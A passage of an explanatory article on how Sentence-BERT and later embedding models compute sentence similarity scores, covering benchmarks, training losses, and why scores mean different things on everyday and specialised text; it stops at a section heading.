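# Sentence-BERT similarity scores and their weaknesses on specialised vocabulary

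## What is a sentence similarity score supposed to measure?

A sentence similarity score is a number that expresses how close two texts are in meaning. Search engines use these scores to match queries with documents, question-and-answer sites use them to find duplicate questions, and researchers use them to find papers related to their own. Many of these systems descend from Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a language model that Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych published in 2019. SBERT turns each text into a list of numbers and scores two texts by comparing their lists. People interpret these scores in quite different ways.

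Two pairs of sentences make the problem concrete. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, their report on a yearly contest for programs that score sentence pairs, give both:

- The bird pair: "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin."
- The canoe pair: "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe."

The bird sentences mean the same thing but share almost no words. They illustrate the top of the contest's 0-to-5 scale. The canoe sentences share nearly all their words but describe different events, and human judges gave them an average of 1.8. A score that tracks meaning should put the bird pair far above the canoe pair.

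### Counting shared words

A language model reads text in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. For word counting it is enough to treat every word as one token. The simplest way to compare two texts is to throw away the word order and keep only a record of which words each text contains, a representation that goes by the name "bag of words". Every word in the vocabulary has its own position in the record, so the text becomes a vector: an ordered list of numbers, most of them zero, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, score two such vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

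$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products. The denominator divides this sum by the vectors' lengths, so that only their direction matters. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Word counts are never negative, so for bags of words it stays between 0 and 1.

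A sentence can be represented as a vector with a 1 for each word it contains and a 0 for every other word. Each canoe sentence has seven different words, six of which occur in both, so their cosine similarity is 6/(√7·√7) ≈ 0.86. The bird sentences have six and eight different words and share only "the", "is" and "in", which gives 3/(√6·√8) ≈ 0.43. Without grammatical words, the canoe pair's score rises to 1 and the bird pair's falls to 0, although humans rank the bird pair as more similar.

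Search engines have long used a refined version of word counting, BM25. It ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. For a query *q* and a document *d*, Jurafsky and Martin write the score as

$$\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N}{df_t}\cdot\frac{tf_{t,d}}{k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{|d_{avg}|}\right)+tf_{t,d}}$$

Here *N* is the number of documents in the collection, *df* the number that contain the word *t*, and *tf* a measure of how often *t* occurs in *d*. The logarithm gives rarer words more weight. In Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo", which occurs in one play, has a weight of 1.57, while "good", which occurs in all of them, has a weight of 0. The fraction increases each time a word is repeated, but by less each time. If *tf* is a plain count, *k* is 1.2 and the document has average length, the fraction is 0.45 for one occurrence and 0.89 for ten. The setting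 *b*, usually 0.75, controls how much a long document's score is lowered for its length.

BM25 does no better on the two pairs. If one bird sentence is the query and the other is in a large collection, they share only words so common that BM25 gives them almost no weight. The canoe sentences share every word that has any weight.

### From words to embeddings

When each word has its own dimension, the vectors don't capture similarity in meaning. Krishna (2026), in a University of Washington lecture, uses the example of someone who searches for "Seattle motel" and would be happy with a page about a "Seattle hotel". The vectors for "motel" and "hotel" are at right angles, just like those for "motel" and "potato". The vectors for "bird" and "birdie" are also at right angles.

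An embedding model replaces this scheme with a learned one. It converts a text into a vector of fixed length and places texts with similar meanings near each other (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). The vector is shorter than a typical word-count vector. The widely used all-mpnet-base-v2, a successor of SBERT, produces 768 numbers for any text, and no position corresponds to a particular word. The model usually maps each token to a vector, revises these vectors over several layers, and then combines them into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, 2025). The combining step is called pooling, and its output is the sentence embedding. The cosine formula then applies as before.

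Sentences that share no content words can now end up close together, as the bird pair should. But which sentences end up close depends on how the model was trained. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* gives the example of a model that has learned to put paraphrases together, which will not necessarily put a question near its correct answer because the two look so different.

### Four readings of a high score

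So a user who sees a high score can take it in at least four ways.

The strictest reading is that the two texts mean the same thing. In *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) count two sentences as similar only if one paraphrases the other or follows from it. The bird pair meets this definition, but the canoe pair does not. A weaker reading is that the texts share a topic. The canoe pair is similar in this sense because both sentences are about a man, a dog and a canoe.

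Relatedness is weaker still and covers any connection in meaning. A surgeon is related to a scalpel, and a tree to its shade, but neither pair is similar. Opposites are also related. Cer and colleagues note that "night" and "day" are highly related but not particularly similar, and that contradictory statements can score high on relatedness.

Relevance is a different kind of relation from similarity because it has a direction. *Semantic Search*, part of the documentation for the SBERT software library Sentence Transformers, distinguishes symmetric search, where the query and result could be swapped, from asymmetric search, where a short question should find a longer passage that answers it. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, distinguishes similarity from relevance in the same way. Cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes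 first, so the score doesn't show which text is the question.

These readings give different results even for ordinary sentences. *SemRel2024* (Ousidhoum, Muhammad and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I caught a cold" and "I hope you feel better soon". The second is a natural response to the first and closely related to it, but the pair would get a low similarity score because the sentences do not say the same thing. In an example from the Sentence Transformers documentation, the best match in meaning for "How to learn Python online?" is "How to learn Python on the web?" That is the right result for a site that merges duplicate questions, but it is useless to a person who wants to learn Python. A list of courses would help them far more, although it is not a paraphrase of the question.

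Even a very good model may not suit every use of similarity scores. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022), a paper from OpenAI, reports that as a 1.2-billion-parameter version of its cpt-text model was trained for longer, its results improved on search and classification but got worse on sentence similarity. The paper suggests that these tasks may define closeness in contradictory ways. For example, a sentence and its negation are both relevant to the same search, but a similarity test should keep them apart. This explanation is a guess that the paper did not test separately, but it is hard to reconcile the opposing results with the idea that similarity is a single quantity.

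### How researchers test the scores

The standard test is semantic textual similarity (STS), the task of predicting how close in meaning people judge two sentences to be. Cer and colleagues give the scale with an example for each level:

| Score | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same meaning | The bird pair |
| 4 | The same apart from unimportant details | "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" against "Two boys are playing a video game" |
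| 3 | Roughly the same, but something important differs or is missing | "John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect" against "'He is not a suspect anymore.' John said" |
| 2 | Different, with some details in common | "They flew out of the nest in groups" against "They flew into the nest together" |
| 1 | Different, but on the same topic | "The woman is playing the violin" against "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |
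| 0 | Completely dissimilar | "The black dog is running through the snow" against "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" |

Five crowd workers scored each English pair from 2017, and the organisers averaged their scores. The scale requires no training in linguistics and is still used. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) maps its six levels onto a range of 0 to 100 in a prompt that asks language models to compare documents.

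The scale mixes sameness of meaning with relatedness, though. Abdalla and colleagues object that levels 1 and 2 bring in topic and shared detail, which belong to relatedness, and that judges often struggle to tell the two levels apart. The canoe pair, at 1.8, falls between these levels. Strong programs in the 2017 contest, all of which predate SBERT, scored it much higher: DT_Team gave it 3.2, ITNLP-AiKF 4.6, ECNU 4.7, BIT 4.9 and FCICU 5.0.

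Researchers usually grade embedding models on STS by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings of the same sentence pairs, one by human score and one by model score. The correlation is 1 when the rankings match exactly, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

Abdalla and colleagues tested how closely people's judgements of similarity and relatedness agree. They had crowd workers pick the most and least related from four sentence pairs at a time, and turned the choices into relatedness scores for 5,500 English pairs. Some of these pairs already had similarity scores from earlier STS data. Within one-point bands of the STS scale, the two human rankings correlated at only 0.19 to 0.49. Pairs within a band differ little in similarity, which lowers the correlation, so agreement over the whole scale is probably better. Still, a model that reproduced one ranking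 perfectly would get the fine ordering of the other wrong.

In the same data, lexical overlap, the share of words that two sentences have in common, correlated with human ratings of relatedness at 0.57. In the 2017 contest, which used the related Pearson correlation, the bag-of-words cosine averaged 0.54 and would have come 23rd among 44 submissions. Sentences that share many words are usually closer in meaning, though the canoe pair is an exception.

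For search, the usual measure is nDCG@10. It adds up the relevance of the first ten results, giving less weight to lower-ranked results, and divides by the total for the best possible order. A score of 1 means no other order could be better, and 0 means none of the first ten results is relevant.

BM25 does well on this measure too. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* reports an average of 0.476 for BM25 across 11 search tasks, against 0.442 for cpt-text L, an embedding model that had no supervised training for search. The largest version, cpt-text XL, reached 0.528 after training on web queries with matching passages.

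### A benchmark of everyday sentences

Most claims that a model is good at similarity rest at least partly on the STS Benchmark, which Cer and colleagues assembled from the English contest data of 2012 to 2017. Its 8,628 sentence pairs come from three non-technical genres: news (4,299), captions of images and videos (3,250), and internet forums (1,079). Typical pairs in MTEB's *STSBenchmark.v2*, a cleaned version in a large collection of embedding tests, are "A man is riding a bicycle" with "A monkey is riding a bike" (scored 2.0) and "A man is fishing" with "A man is exercising" (0.5). Theron (2023), in *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation*, applied a readability formula to the benchmark and placed 65% of the pairs at or below high-school level.

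A good result on such sentences may not carry over to other text. *Why is sentence similarity benchmark not predictive of application-oriented task performance?* (Abe, Yokoi and colleagues, 2022) compares 23 similarity methods on the STS Benchmark and on two practical tasks, grading machine translations and finding passages that answer a query. The methods' ranking on STS agreed well with their ranking on passage search (a Spearman correlation of 0.83) but poorly with their ranking on translation (0.40). For example, an SBERT model built on MPNet scored 0.86 on STS, against 0.55 for BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts one by one. On translation, the SBERT model scored 0.66 and BERTScore 0.76.

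Abe and colleagues also found that STS results were a weaker guide for search when the STS data covered the vocabulary poorly. The correlation with STS results was 0.85 on the 100 search examples whose words were covered best and 0.67 on the 100 whose words were covered worst. The evidence is mixed, though, because the translation task showed no such gap (0.272 with the best coverage and 0.276 with the poorest). Neither task involved a specialised field as such.

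### What counts as jargon

Specialised text contains many unfamiliar words. "Jargon" here covers terms that are rare in general text, everyday words with a special sense in some field, and abbreviations.

"Myocardial infarction" is a rare term that means the same as "heart attack" but shares no words with it. The abbreviation "MI" shares no words with either, and outside a hospital it is more likely to mean Michigan. Rare terms and abbreviations both create bird pairs, which have the same meaning in different words. Everyday words with a special sense tend to create the opposite, pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. Theron quotes two headlines from the STS Benchmark, "china stocks close mixed friday" and "chinese stocks close higher midday friday", with a human score below 3. "Mixed" is a market term meaning that some prices rose and others fell, and a reader who does not know this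 sense can easily miss the difference between the headlines.

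## How does Sentence-BERT turn two sentences into a score?

By 2019 language models could already judge sentence pairs well, but they were too slow to search a large collection. BERT, a language model that Google had published the year before, had set a record on the STS Benchmark. To score a pair, BERT reads both sentences as one input, with a special marker between them, and outputs a single number. Researchers call a model that works this way a cross-encoder. It has to run once for every pair, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, give the example of finding the two most similar sentences among *n* = 10,000, which requires

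$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}=49{,}995{,}000$$

runs. On a V100, a powerful graphics processor at the time, this takes about 65 hours. Finding the closest match for one new question among the 40 million on the question-and-answer site Quora would take over 50 hours.

SBERT is a bi-encoder, which means it embeds each sentence separately and then compares the vectors. The search among 10,000 sentences therefore needs 10,000 runs, which take about 5 seconds. Computing the 50 million cosines adds only about 0.01 seconds because each requires little arithmetic. SBERT's advantage grows with the size of the collection. At the same speeds, 100,000 sentences would take the cross-encoder about nine months and SBERT about a minute. For Quora, an index that avoids comparing the new question with every stored vector cuts the search to a few milliseconds.

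SBERT is fast because it compresses each sentence into one vector and reuses that vector for every later comparison. As a result, it cannot compare the words of one sentence directly with the words of the other, as a cross-encoder can.

### From tokens to a cosine

In SBERT, a tokeniser first splits each sentence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the encoder, then looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through 12 layers, or 24 in the large version. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the other tokens in the sentence, so by the last layer the vector for "bank" in "river bank" differs from the one in "savings bank". Pooling then averages each sentence's token vectors, and the cosine similarity of the two averages is the score.

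The made-up example below uses vectors of three numbers, while those in BERT's smaller version have 768. It also leaves out the special tokens that BERT adds at the start and end of a text.

| Sentence | Token vectors from the encoder | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "Birds bathe" | birds (3, 0, 1), bathe (1, 4, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| "A sparrow washes" | a (0, 2, 2), sparrow (2, 0, 2), washes (1, 4, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |
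| "Stocks fell" | stocks (3, −2, −1), fell (1, 0, −3) | (2, −1, −2) |

All three averages have length 3, so the scores are easy to work out. For the two bird sentences,

$$\cos=\frac{2\cdot1+2\cdot2+1\cdot2}{3\cdot3}=\frac{8}{9}\approx0.89$$

For "Birds bathe" and "Stocks fell", the numerator is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so the score is 0. The two bird sentences share no words, but they score high because the encoder gave similar vectors to "bathe" and "washes", and to "birds" and "sparrow".

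The average gives every token the same weight, so "a" counts as much as "sparrow", whereas BM25 would give "a" almost no weight. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the vector of a single technical term makes up one twentieth of the average, although the term also influences the vectors of its neighbours inside the encoder.

Averaging also ignores the order of the vectors. Older methods such as GloVe (2014) give each word the same vector in every sentence, so the averages for the two canoe sentences are almost the same, since only the words "with" and "in" differ. BERT's vectors depend on context, so the vector for "dog" can differ depending on whether the dog is carrying or being carried. Whether the average still reflects that difference depends on what the model learned in training.

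### Why plain BERT is not enough

Before SBERT, researchers averaged BERT's token vectors to get a sentence vector, or used only the vector of the special token at the start of the text. Reimers and Gurevych compared both shortcuts with older methods and with SBERT on seven STS datasets. None of the methods was trained on STS ratings. The figures are Spearman correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

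| Method | Average of seven datasets | STS Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, vector of the first token | 29.19 | 16.50 |
| BERT, average of token vectors | 54.81 | 46.35 |
| GloVe, average of word vectors | 61.32 | 58.02 |
| InferSent | 65.01 | 68.03 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 71.22 | 74.92 |
| SBERT-NLI-base | 74.89 | 77.03 |
| SBERT-NLI-large | 76.55 | 79.23 |

Plain BERT did worse than GloVe, a much simpler method, but its vectors may still contain the relevant information. Reimers and Gurevych also tested the embeddings on seven classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. A small classifier learned how much weight to give each position in the embedding, and averaged BERT vectors beat GloVe by 84.94% to 81.52%. Cosine similarity instead gives every position equal weight, however useful it is. SBERT's extra training changes the embeddings so that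 a plain cosine works.

SBERT scored lower than the Universal Sentence Encoder, an earlier model from Google, on only one dataset, a set of relatedness ratings called SICK-R (72.91 for SBERT-NLI-base against 76.69). Reimers and Gurevych suggest that the Google model's training data suited SICK-R better because it included news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums. SBERT had been trained only on Wikipedia, through BERT, and on sentence pairs written for a different task. So the choice of training text made a difference even on ordinary English.

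### Learning distances from labels

Training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the model's output is wrong. Each training step runs the same encoder on each sentence of an example, computes the loss from the embeddings, and adjusts the encoder's weights slightly to lower it. Reimers and Gurevych used one of three losses, depending on the training data.

The models in the table learned from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Two datasets, SNLI with 570,000 pairs and MultiNLI with 430,000, label each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Suppose the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on stage". Then "A man is making music" is an entailment, "The man is asleep" is a contradiction, and "The man is famous" is neutral. SBERT predicts the label from the two embeddings *u* and *v*:

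$$o=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_t\,(u,\,v,\,|u-v|)\big)$$

Here |*u* − *v*| is the difference between the embeddings at each position, with any minus signs dropped. Joining *u*, *v* and |*u* − *v*| gives 2,304 numbers if each embedding has 768. The learned weights *W* turn these into one number per label, and softmax converts those into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

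Training with this formula puts the embeddings at useful distances, even though the formula contains no cosine and SBERT discards the classifier afterwards. The classifier can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can easily tell the labels apart if the differences |*u* − *v*| are small when one sentence follows from the other and large when the two conflict. Training changes the encoder along with the classifier, so it can move the embeddings to make this true. Reimers and Gurevych give essentially the same explanation, that the difference term brings similar pairs closer and pushes dissimilar pairs apart.

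They tested the design by changing the classifier's inputs and scoring each version on the development part of the STS Benchmark:

| Inputs to the classifier | Spearman × 100 |
|---|---|
| Both embeddings and their difference (SBERT's choice) | 80.78 |
| Both embeddings, their difference and their position-by-position product | 80.44 |
| Both embeddings and their position-by-position product | 77.44 |
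| Only the difference | 69.78 |
| Only the two embeddings | 66.04 |

With only *u* and *v*, the classifier scores each label by adding one sum over *u* to another over *v*, and the result is poor because no term compares the two. Adding the difference, |*u* − *v*|, gains almost 15 points. Reimers and Gurevych call the difference the most important component, but adding the position-by-position product instead gains 11 points. The classifier apparently needs some direct comparison of the embeddings, and the difference was the better of the two they tried. The difference alone is not enough either, likely partly because it is the same whichever sentence comes first, while entailment has a direction (playing a guitar implies making music, but not the reverse).

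This kind of training suits the stricter readings of similarity because it labels contradictions differently from entailments, even though a sentence and its contradiction share a topic and often most of their words. It is also quick, because BERT already supplies most of what the model needs. One pass through the data was enough, and Reimers and Gurevych report that tuning SBERT takes less than 20 minutes.

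### Learning from ratings and triplets

Where people have rated how similar two sentences are, SBERT can train on the cosine directly. With *y* as the human rating, the loss for one pair is the squared error

$$\big(\cos(u,v)-y\big)^2$$

The rating has to be on a scale that the cosine can match. For example, dividing the STS score by 5 turns the canoe pair's 1.8 into 0.36. If a model scored the pair at 0.86, the loss would be (0.86 − 0.36)² = 0.25, and training would push the two embeddings apart.

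SBERT-base scored 77.03 on the STS Benchmark after training on inference data alone, 84.67 after training on the benchmark's own 5,749 training pairs, and 85.35 after training on the inference data and then those pairs. The gain from the benchmark pairs is large for so few examples, but the training and test sentences come from the same mix of news, captions and forums.

The third loss needs no ratings at all, only triplets: an anchor sentence *a*, a sentence *p* that belongs with it, and a sentence *n* that does not. With *s* for the embeddings, the loss is

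$$\max\big(\lVert s_a-s_p\rVert-\lVert s_a-s_n\rVert+\epsilon,\;0\big)$$

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two embeddings. The margin ε, which Reimers and Gurevych set to 1, is how much closer *p* must be to the anchor than *n* is. If *p* is at distance 2 from the anchor and *n* at 2.5, the loss is 0.5. Once *n* is at distance 3 or more, the loss is 0 and the triplet has no effect on training.

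One Sentence-BERT model was trained on about 1.8 million triplets of sentences from Wikipedia. Each triplet has an anchor sentence, a sentence *p* from the same section of the article, and a sentence *n* from a different section, and the model learns to place the anchor closer to *p* than to *n*. In one triplet from the article on the broadcaster Alice Arnold, the anchor is about joining the BBC's radio drama company, *p* is about media attention in 2012, and *n* is about her fondness for golf. On articles it had not seen, SBERT-base placed *p* closer than *n* 80% of the time, compared with 74% for an earlier model and 50% for guessing. This model learned another kind of closeness, since sentences from the same section need not say anything similar.

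The pooling method mattered much more when SBERT was trained on ratings than on inference labels. Reimers and Gurevych compared three methods: averaging the token vectors, using only the first token's vector, and taking the highest value at each vector position. On the development data, these scored 80.78, 79.80 and 79.07 after training on inference labels, and 87.44, 86.62 and 69.92 after training on ratings. Averaging scored highest both times and became SBERT's default.

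### Where the cross-encoder stays ahead

According to the SBERT paper's summary, the model keeps BERT's accuracy. This holds for the base models trained only on the STS Benchmark, where the BERT cross-encoder scored 84.30 and SBERT 84.67. When natural language inference data was added to the training, the cross-encoder rose to 88.33 but SBERT only to 85.35.

A test on arguments produced a wider gap. The Argument Facet Similarity corpus contains 6,000 pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. People rated each pair from 0 (different topic) to 5 (equivalent). A high rating requires the same claim and similar reasoning, and the paired arguments overlap in wording much less than STS sentences do. Reimers and Gurevych tested the models in two ways, once with all three topics in the training data and once with the test topic left out:

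| Model | Topics seen in training | Unseen topic |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (cross-encoder) | 74.84 | 57.23 |
| SBERT-base | 74.13 | 50.65 |
| BERT-large (cross-encoder) | 76.38 | 60.34 |
| SBERT-large | 75.93 | 53.10 |

SBERT was almost level with the cross-encoder on familiar topics but about 7 points behind on an unseen topic. Both kinds of model scored much lower on the unseen topic than on familiar ones, with SBERT-base dropping 23 points and BERT-base 18. A word-count method that gives rare words extra weight scored 42.95 without any training on the arguments, less than 8 points below SBERT-base's score on an unseen topic.

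Reimers and Gurevych attribute the gap between BERT and SBERT on new topics to the difference in design. BERT can compare two arguments word by word even if their topic is new. SBERT has to map each argument to a vector on its own, placing arguments with similar claims and reasons near each other even when the topic is unfamiliar. The researchers think SBERT would need more than two training topics to learn this, but they did not test that by adding topics, and three topics are few to generalise from. Still, both models use the same encoder and the gap appears only on new topics, which fits the explanation well. A specialised field is also an unfamiliar topic for a model trained on everyday text, though the arguments here were in ordinary English.

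### A billion pairs instead of labels

People have to produce the labels and ratings, which limits how much data such a model can learn from. Most later models use contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of non-matching texts apart. It needs only pairs of texts that belong together, and the web has many of these, such as questions with their answers and papers with the papers they cite.

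The best-known results are all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, which came out of a community project that Hugging Face's *Train a Sentence Embedding Model with 1 Billion Training Pairs* describes. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In each training step the model embeds a batch of *n* pairs, each with an anchor *a* and its partner *p*. For every anchor, the partners of all the other anchors serve as wrong answers, so nobody has to collect non-matching texts. The loss is

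$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp\big(C\cos(a_i,p_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(C\cos(a_i,p_j)\big)}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right partner among all *n* candidates. The formula's name is MultipleNegativesRankingLoss in the Sentence Transformers library and InfoNCE in much of the research literature.

One of the project's examples pairs the question "How many people live in Berlin?" with the answer "Around 3.5 million people live in Berlin". Suppose the batch has three pairs, and the question's cosine similarity is 0.8 with the right answer, 0.6 with "The capital of France is Paris" and 0.1 with an answer about films. With *C* = 20, the right answer gets a probability of 0.98 and the question adds only 0.02 to the sum. With *C* = 1, the ranking is the same but the probability is 0.43.

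The factor *C* is necessary because cosines range only from −1 to 1. In a batch of 1,024 pairs, the size used to train the two models, a *C* of 1 would give the right partner a probability of only 0.7%, even if its cosine were 1 and the other 1,023 were all −1. The usual value of *C* is 20, which Sentence Transformers' *Losses* also describes as a "temperature" of 0.05, or 1/*C*.

This loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so adding 0.1 to all three cosines in the Berlin example would not change it. The training therefore rewards a model for ranking the right partner first. Unlike training on human ratings, it does not tie a particular score to a particular degree of similarity.

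What the model learns also depends on the wrong answers in the batch. Large batches help because they contain more wrong answers. "Hard negatives", wrong answers that are difficult to tell from the right one, also help. In Hugging Face's example, questions asking for the capitals of France and the US take a precise reading to tell apart, while a question about Star Wars films is easy to distinguish from either. To get more hard negatives, the project drew most of each batch from a single dataset, but mixed in at least one other so that the model also learned how whole topics relate. Random batches still contain many easy cases, in which the topic or a few shared words are enough to identify the right answer.

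### What the training pairs teach

The documentation pages for the two models, Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* and Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*, list the same 1.17 billion training pairs:

| Source | Pairs (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 726.5 | 62.1% |
| Academic papers (the S2ORC collection) | 210.7 | 18.0% |
| Duplicate questions from WikiAnswers | 77.4 | 6.6% |
| Stack Exchange questions, answers and duplicates | 68.9 | 5.9% |
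| Questions with answers (PAQ) | 64.4 | 5.5% |
| Search queries with passages (MS MARCO) | 9.1 | 0.8% |
| Inference data (SNLI and MultiNLI) | 0.3 | 0.02% |
| All others | 12.8 | 1.1% |

The models trained for 100,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, or about 102 million pairs, which is less than a tenth of the total. The project also gave each dataset its own sampling weight, so the shares in training may differ from those in the table.

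Inference data, which were used to train the original SBERT, make up very little of the training data for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Most of the newer model's training pairs are texts that are related but do not mean the same thing. For example, a Reddit comment is paired with its reply, and a paper with one that it cites. Conversations can supply pairs such as "I caught a cold" and "I hope you feel better soon". A high score from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is therefore more likely than one from SBERT-NLI-base to indicate relatedness or relevance, even though both models use the same cosine measure.

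General-purpose models are trained on a great deal of technical vocabulary as well as everyday language. Almost a fifth of the pairs on the list come from academic papers. They match abstracts with the abstracts of cited papers, titles with cited titles, and titles with their own abstracts. But a citation links papers on the same subject, whether or not they reach the same result, so these pairs do little to train a model to separate two papers that use the same terms and make opposite claims.

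The two models differ mainly in size. The smaller, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces embeddings of 384 numbers instead of 768. Hugging Face lists it with six layers and about 22.7 million parameters, the adjustable weights of the network. Both models average the token vectors, as SBERT does, and then scale the result to length 1, so the cosine of two embeddings is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions.

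Both models also have an input limit. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts off any text after 256 tokens and all-mpnet-base-v2 after 384, without raising an error. The removed text has no effect on the score, so two long reports with similar introductions and different findings could get a high score based on their introductions alone. Both models were trained only on texts of up to 128 tokens.

Hugging Face's *Training and Finetuning Multi-Vector Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* (2026) measured the effect of such limits in a search test on medical passages averaging 941 tokens. Cutting off the text lowered nDCG@10 by up to 0.24, considerably more than any difference between types of model. A limit of 256 tokens would keep only about the first quarter of an average passage. Poor results on long technical documents may therefore have nothing to do with their vocabulary.

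### The library and the current models

The UKP Lab in Darmstadt, where Reimers and Gurevych worked, created the Sentence Transformers library, and Hugging Face now maintains it. According to the library's *Pretrained Models* page, users have published over 6,000 embedding models for it. The page lists all-mpnet-base-v2 as the best in quality of the library's own general-purpose models, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as five times faster and still good in quality.

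Other checkpoints in the library serve narrower purposes. SPECTER, trained on citations, finds similar scientific papers. The multi-qa models, trained on 215 million question-answer pairs, find answers to a query rather than paraphrases of it. For the query "How big is London", multi-qa-mpnet-base-cos-v1 gives 0.61 to a sentence with the city's population, 0.47 to one about its financial district and 0.27 to one about British exports of goods. Counting shared words would have ranked the financial district sentence above the population sentence, because it shares "is" and "London" with the query, while the population sentence shares only "London".

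Bi-encoders are now one of four model types in the library. Cross-encoders are another, and people often use them to re-rank the first results of a faster model. Sparse encoders produce long vectors that are mostly zeros, rather like word counts. Version 6.0, from August 2026, added multi-vector models, a compromise between the bi-encoder and the cross-encoder. These skip pooling and keep one small vector for each token. With *q* for the query's token vectors and *d* for the document's, the score is

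$$\sum_i \max_j\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

For each query token, the formula finds the best match among the document's tokens and adds up the scores of these matches. As Hugging Face explains, this preserves details that a single vector averages away, which usually improves search but requires a much larger index.

The strongest embedding models of 2026 are far larger than the two classic checkpoints, and many start from a large language model instead of BERT. No single model leads everywhere. In mid-2025 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding models had the highest scores of any openly available models on MTEB, a large collection of embedding tests. NVIDIA later announced in *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B Model Tops the Multilingual Text Retrieval Leaderboard* that its model was the top open model on MMTEB, a multilingual extension of MTEB with more than 500 tasks in over 250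 languages.

Newer models include Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (February 2026), which has 677 million parameters and accepts texts of up to 32,000 tokens. It averages 71.7 on the English version of MTEB and 67.7 on MMTEB, the best result for a multilingual model with under a billion parameters when it came out. *Open multilingual text embeddings that top nine major benchmarks* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, May 2026) presents ML-Embed, a family of models with 140 million to 8 billion parameters that came first on 9 of 17 MTEB benchmarks. Zilliz, a database company, compared ten models in *How to Choose the Best Embedding Model for RAG in 2026* and found that Google's commercial model, Gemini Embedding 2, was the best all-rounder, though other models beat it on individual tasks.

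Despite their size, these models have much in common with the older ones. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, which introduced the E5 models in 2022, had already applied the in-batch method to a large collection of text pairs from the web, and Sentence Transformers' *Loss Overview* still lists the in-batch loss as a common choice for top-performing models. Jina's model combines contrastive losses with imitation of a larger embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B. But a newer model may have been trained on far more technical text than SBERT was, and it may process a whole document where all-MiniLM-L6-v2 processes a paragraph or two, so it may not have the same weaknesses. Sentence Transformers also warns that models with high scores on the MTEB leaderboard do not necessarily do well on a user's own task, and advises trying several.

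## What does a score of 0.8 mean?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 means that the angle between two embeddings is about 37 degrees. It does not mean that the texts share 80% of their meaning, and a pair at 0.8 is not twice as similar as a pair at 0.4. The same two texts can score 0.8 with one model and higher or lower with another.

In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) scored the 1,379 test pairs of the STS Benchmark with six common models. People had rated 24.5% of these pairs 4 or higher on a scale from 0 to 5, which is 0.8 or higher when rescaled to 0 to 1.

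| Model | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Pairs scoring at least 0.8 | Share of those that people also rate at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

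All six models rank the pairs about equally well, and e5-base-v2 ranks them best. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 have an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 under the first three models, 0.63 under bge-base and about 0.2 under e5-base-v2 and gte-base. On the original scale, 0.76 is close to level 4 (the same apart from unimportant details) and 0.2 is level 1 (different, but on the same topic).

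### Why training fixes no scale

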